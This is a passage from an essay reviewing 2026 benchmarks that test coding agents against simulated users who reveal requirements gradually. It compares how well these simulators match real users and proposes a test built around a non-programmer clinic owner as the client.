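In SWE-Clar, the client is no longer available once building starts. Li and colleagues also let two models keep asking questions as they coded, and both did worse. Luna passed 26% of tasks instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 13% instead of 39%. The models' understanding of the requirements also declined. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers.

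These were the two lowest-scoring models on understanding, and stronger ones might do better. But the result supports asking the important questions before the physiotherapist starts seeing patients. It is consistent with HiL-Bench's finding that exploration reveals gaps, because an agent can explore the files and ask its questions before writing code.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the user brings up requirements during the work. It gave a simulated user the full descriptions of 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks. This user opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's files after each stage, and adds or corrects requirements one at a time.

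Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had the full description from the start, and 26.7% when it worked with this user. GPT 5.5's success rate fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Claude's average cost per task more than doubled, from $5.09 to $11.80. Since the same final tests applied in both cases, much of the drop came from having to handle requirements that came in stages.

The researchers classified the causes of 287 failures, some of which had more than one. About a third of the causes were technical mistakes, and about another third were forgotten requirements, which the user had stated earlier but the agent never built. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%. In another 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, so the test was at fault.

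The physiotherapist will also think of requirements as she tries out drafts. An agent is less likely to forget them if it keeps a written list and retests every item after each change.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Together* from real conversations instead of existing benchmarks. Among 11,260 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, they found 109 they could turn into repeatable tasks. A simulated user has the original developer's aims and speaks only when the work of the agent being tested calls for it.

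Wu and colleagues measured how well each agent's code worked and how much correction the agent needed, and found that stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections. They also scored the simulated user, using a weighted average of the share of the original requests it conveyed (70%) and the share of its messages that stayed within the original scope (30%). A low score means the agent may have faced a different task from the one in the recording.

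*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of the physiotherapist starting with an empty folder. In it, agents build 480 whole projects from vague requests derived from existing open-source software. Each request comes in three levels of detail, with the same final tests for all three. Those tests check only what the software does, so the agent can choose its own design and even a different programming language from the original.

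Peng and colleagues let the simulated user reply only with prepared records of what they removed, so that it cannot invent requirements. Asking questions recovered only part of the loss from vague requests. Agents that uncovered more requirements did not always pass more tests, because they also had to retain those requirements and fit them together in a working project. SWE-Clar and SWE-INTERACT report similar findings, so a test that stops once the agent has asked its questions can miss a large part of the problem.

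### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Researchers use simulated users largely for practical reasons. Mu and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT with human participants, then switched to a simulation for wider tests because people are expensive and make results hard to reproduce. The simulation was meant to be faithful, but it left out the participants' ignorance, impatience and mistakes.

Even a simulated client that can see every requirement makes errors. In SWE-Clar, the supervisor sent back the client's first reply for revision on 561 of 4,418 questions. About 300 of those first replies were wrong. After revision, about 58 of the 561 final replies were wrong, including some that had been right before. The supervisor therefore makes the test fairer to agents but the client less realistic, because nobody corrects a real client's replies before the agent sees them.

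*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones. The researchers took 89 recorded coding sessions, stopped each at every point where the real user had replied, and had several simulators write the next message. A language model rated how similar each message was to the real one in content and style. The researchers then used the simulators in full sessions with new agents and looked for behaviour that didn't match the recordings.

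| Simulated user | Similarity to real replies (0–100) | Most common error | Sessions with that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | Requesting extra work the real user never wanted | 52% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | Letting the agent continue where the real user stepped in | 96% |
| SWE-INTERACT, adapted | 35.0 | Requesting extra work | 70% |
| Model with a list of goals | 26.3 | Making requests too early | 78% |

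Kim and colleagues built the simulator that came first, and they had to adapt SWE-INTERACT's user to sessions it wasn't designed for. The similarity scores are also hard to judge without knowing how much one person's replies vary from day to day. The errors are easier to interpret, and every simulator made them often.

Another of their experiments tested whether simulated users can recognise a better agent. One agent was told to avoid everything the real user had objected to, and another was told to repeat it. The first agent should finish more of the work with fewer messages from the user. It won 66.3% of comparisons with SWE-WhatIf's simulator, against 50% expected by chance. It won 55.6% with the SWE-Together simulator and 50.6% with the SWE-INTERACT simulator, neither clearly better than chance.

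Sixteen people also read replays of their own sessions in which a simulation took their place. They said 49% of its messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% didn't. Some found the simulation too formal or too insistent.

The model that simulates the user can change which agent appears best. When Claude Opus 4.7 played the user in SWE-INTERACT, GPT 5.5 solved 25.3% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7%. When GPT 5.5 played the user, the GPT 5.5 agent solved 24.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30.7%. With 75 tasks, the reversal could be due to chance, but it could also be because GPT 5.5, as the user, inspected the agents' files four or five times as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did.

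A model's rank can also depend on how detailed the request is. When Kim and colleagues ranked five models on 58 tasks, GPT-6 Sol came first on tasks with detailed opening requests, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first on those with brief ones. The groups were small, at 26 and 32 tasks, but if the pattern holds, a non-programmer who relies on a ranking based on detailed requests could choose the wrong agent.

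It isn't clear whether simulated users make agents look better or worse overall. Raghavendra and colleagues cite several studies, including *Lost in Simulation* and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* (both 2026), that warn that simulated users can be too cooperative and inflate agents' success. *Ambig-SWE* acknowledges the same risk. But some simulators withhold information that a talkative client would volunteer, and ClarifyCodeBench tells an agent that nothing is unclear whenever it asks a question that isn't on the benchmark's list, even a sensible one.

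None of these comparisons covers non-programmers. The recorded sessions come from developers who chose to publish them. SWE-INTERACT simulates an "Expert Nitpicker", a senior developer who might demand an exact function name. *SWE-Journey* (2026) covers four types of user found in real interactions, but all four are still people who use coding assistants.

### A test with a non-programmer as the client

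A better test would separate what the client knows from what the software must do. In the usual recipe, one document serves both purposes. For a booking page, researchers could observe a real clinic and have specialists write the full requirements, including the security rules. They could then interview the owner and give the simulated client only what she knows. Its instructions would have four parts:

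- **Things she can state**, such as her prices and cancellation policy.
- **Things she recognises only when she sees them**, such as a missing gap between appointments for writing notes.
- **Things she gets wrong**, such as saying that follow-up visits last thirty minutes when her diary shows forty.
- **Things she doesn't know**, such as how the database should restrict access to records.

The client would never see the specialists' requirements. If the agent asked about something she didn't know, she would sometimes say she didn't know, sometimes say "whatever you think is best", and sometimes pick an option at random. The researchers should base the frequency of each response on how often real non-programmers give it when asked the same questions.

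The agent should be able to discover the user's mistakes. Suppose she says her visits take thirty minutes, but her diary shows they take forty. If the agent can read the diary, it should notice the difference and ask her about it. An agent that accepts thirty minutes would build a page with overlapping appointments, and one that uses forty without asking would overrule her. The test should distinguish all three responses.

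| What to score | How to measure it | Example from the booking page |
|---|---|---|
| Visible behaviour | Acceptance tests based on how the clinic works | A patient can book a course of six sessions |
| Hidden security needs | Attacks on the finished software that nobody mentions to the agent | One patient tries to open another's record |
| Disclosed assumptions | The share of important unasked choices that the agent reports in terms the client understands | "Patients can cancel until the day before" |
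| Useful warnings | Whether real non-programmers take the right action after reading them | A former colleague can still log in to the clinic's website account, and only the owner can remove him |
| Burden | The client's time, and the number of questions she couldn't answer or didn't need to | Twelve minutes and one unanswerable question |

The attacks could reuse flaws that agents have introduced before, such as those in the replay experiment. To score how well an agent reports its assumptions, reviewers would examine the request, the conversation and the code for important choices that the agent made alone. The score should also penalise padding. If the agent made ten such choices and its report listed forty items, including eight of those choices, the report's recall would be 80%, its precision 20% and its F1 32%.

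Some test tasks should contain a risk that only the client can resolve, and others should contain none, so that an agent can't score well by warning about everything. Some requests should also be fully specified, to reveal agents that ask needless questions.

Combining the scores into one number would be a mistake. Kim and colleagues multiply an agent's success by (messages the real user sent + 1) / (messages the simulated user sent + 1). If the agent meets 80% of the goals but needs nine messages where the real user sent five, it scores 0.8 × 6/10 = 0.48. This works when the main concern is the developer's time. On a booking page, the same formula would let an agent make up for exposed patient records by asking fewer questions. Security should be a separate requirement that an agent either meets or fails.

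Running the whole test with two different models as the client would show whether the results depend on the simulator. The researchers should also repeat a sample of the tasks with real small-business owners, who would use the software for a few days before judging it. If the simulated and real clients favour different agents, developers should trust the real clients' results and correct the simulation.
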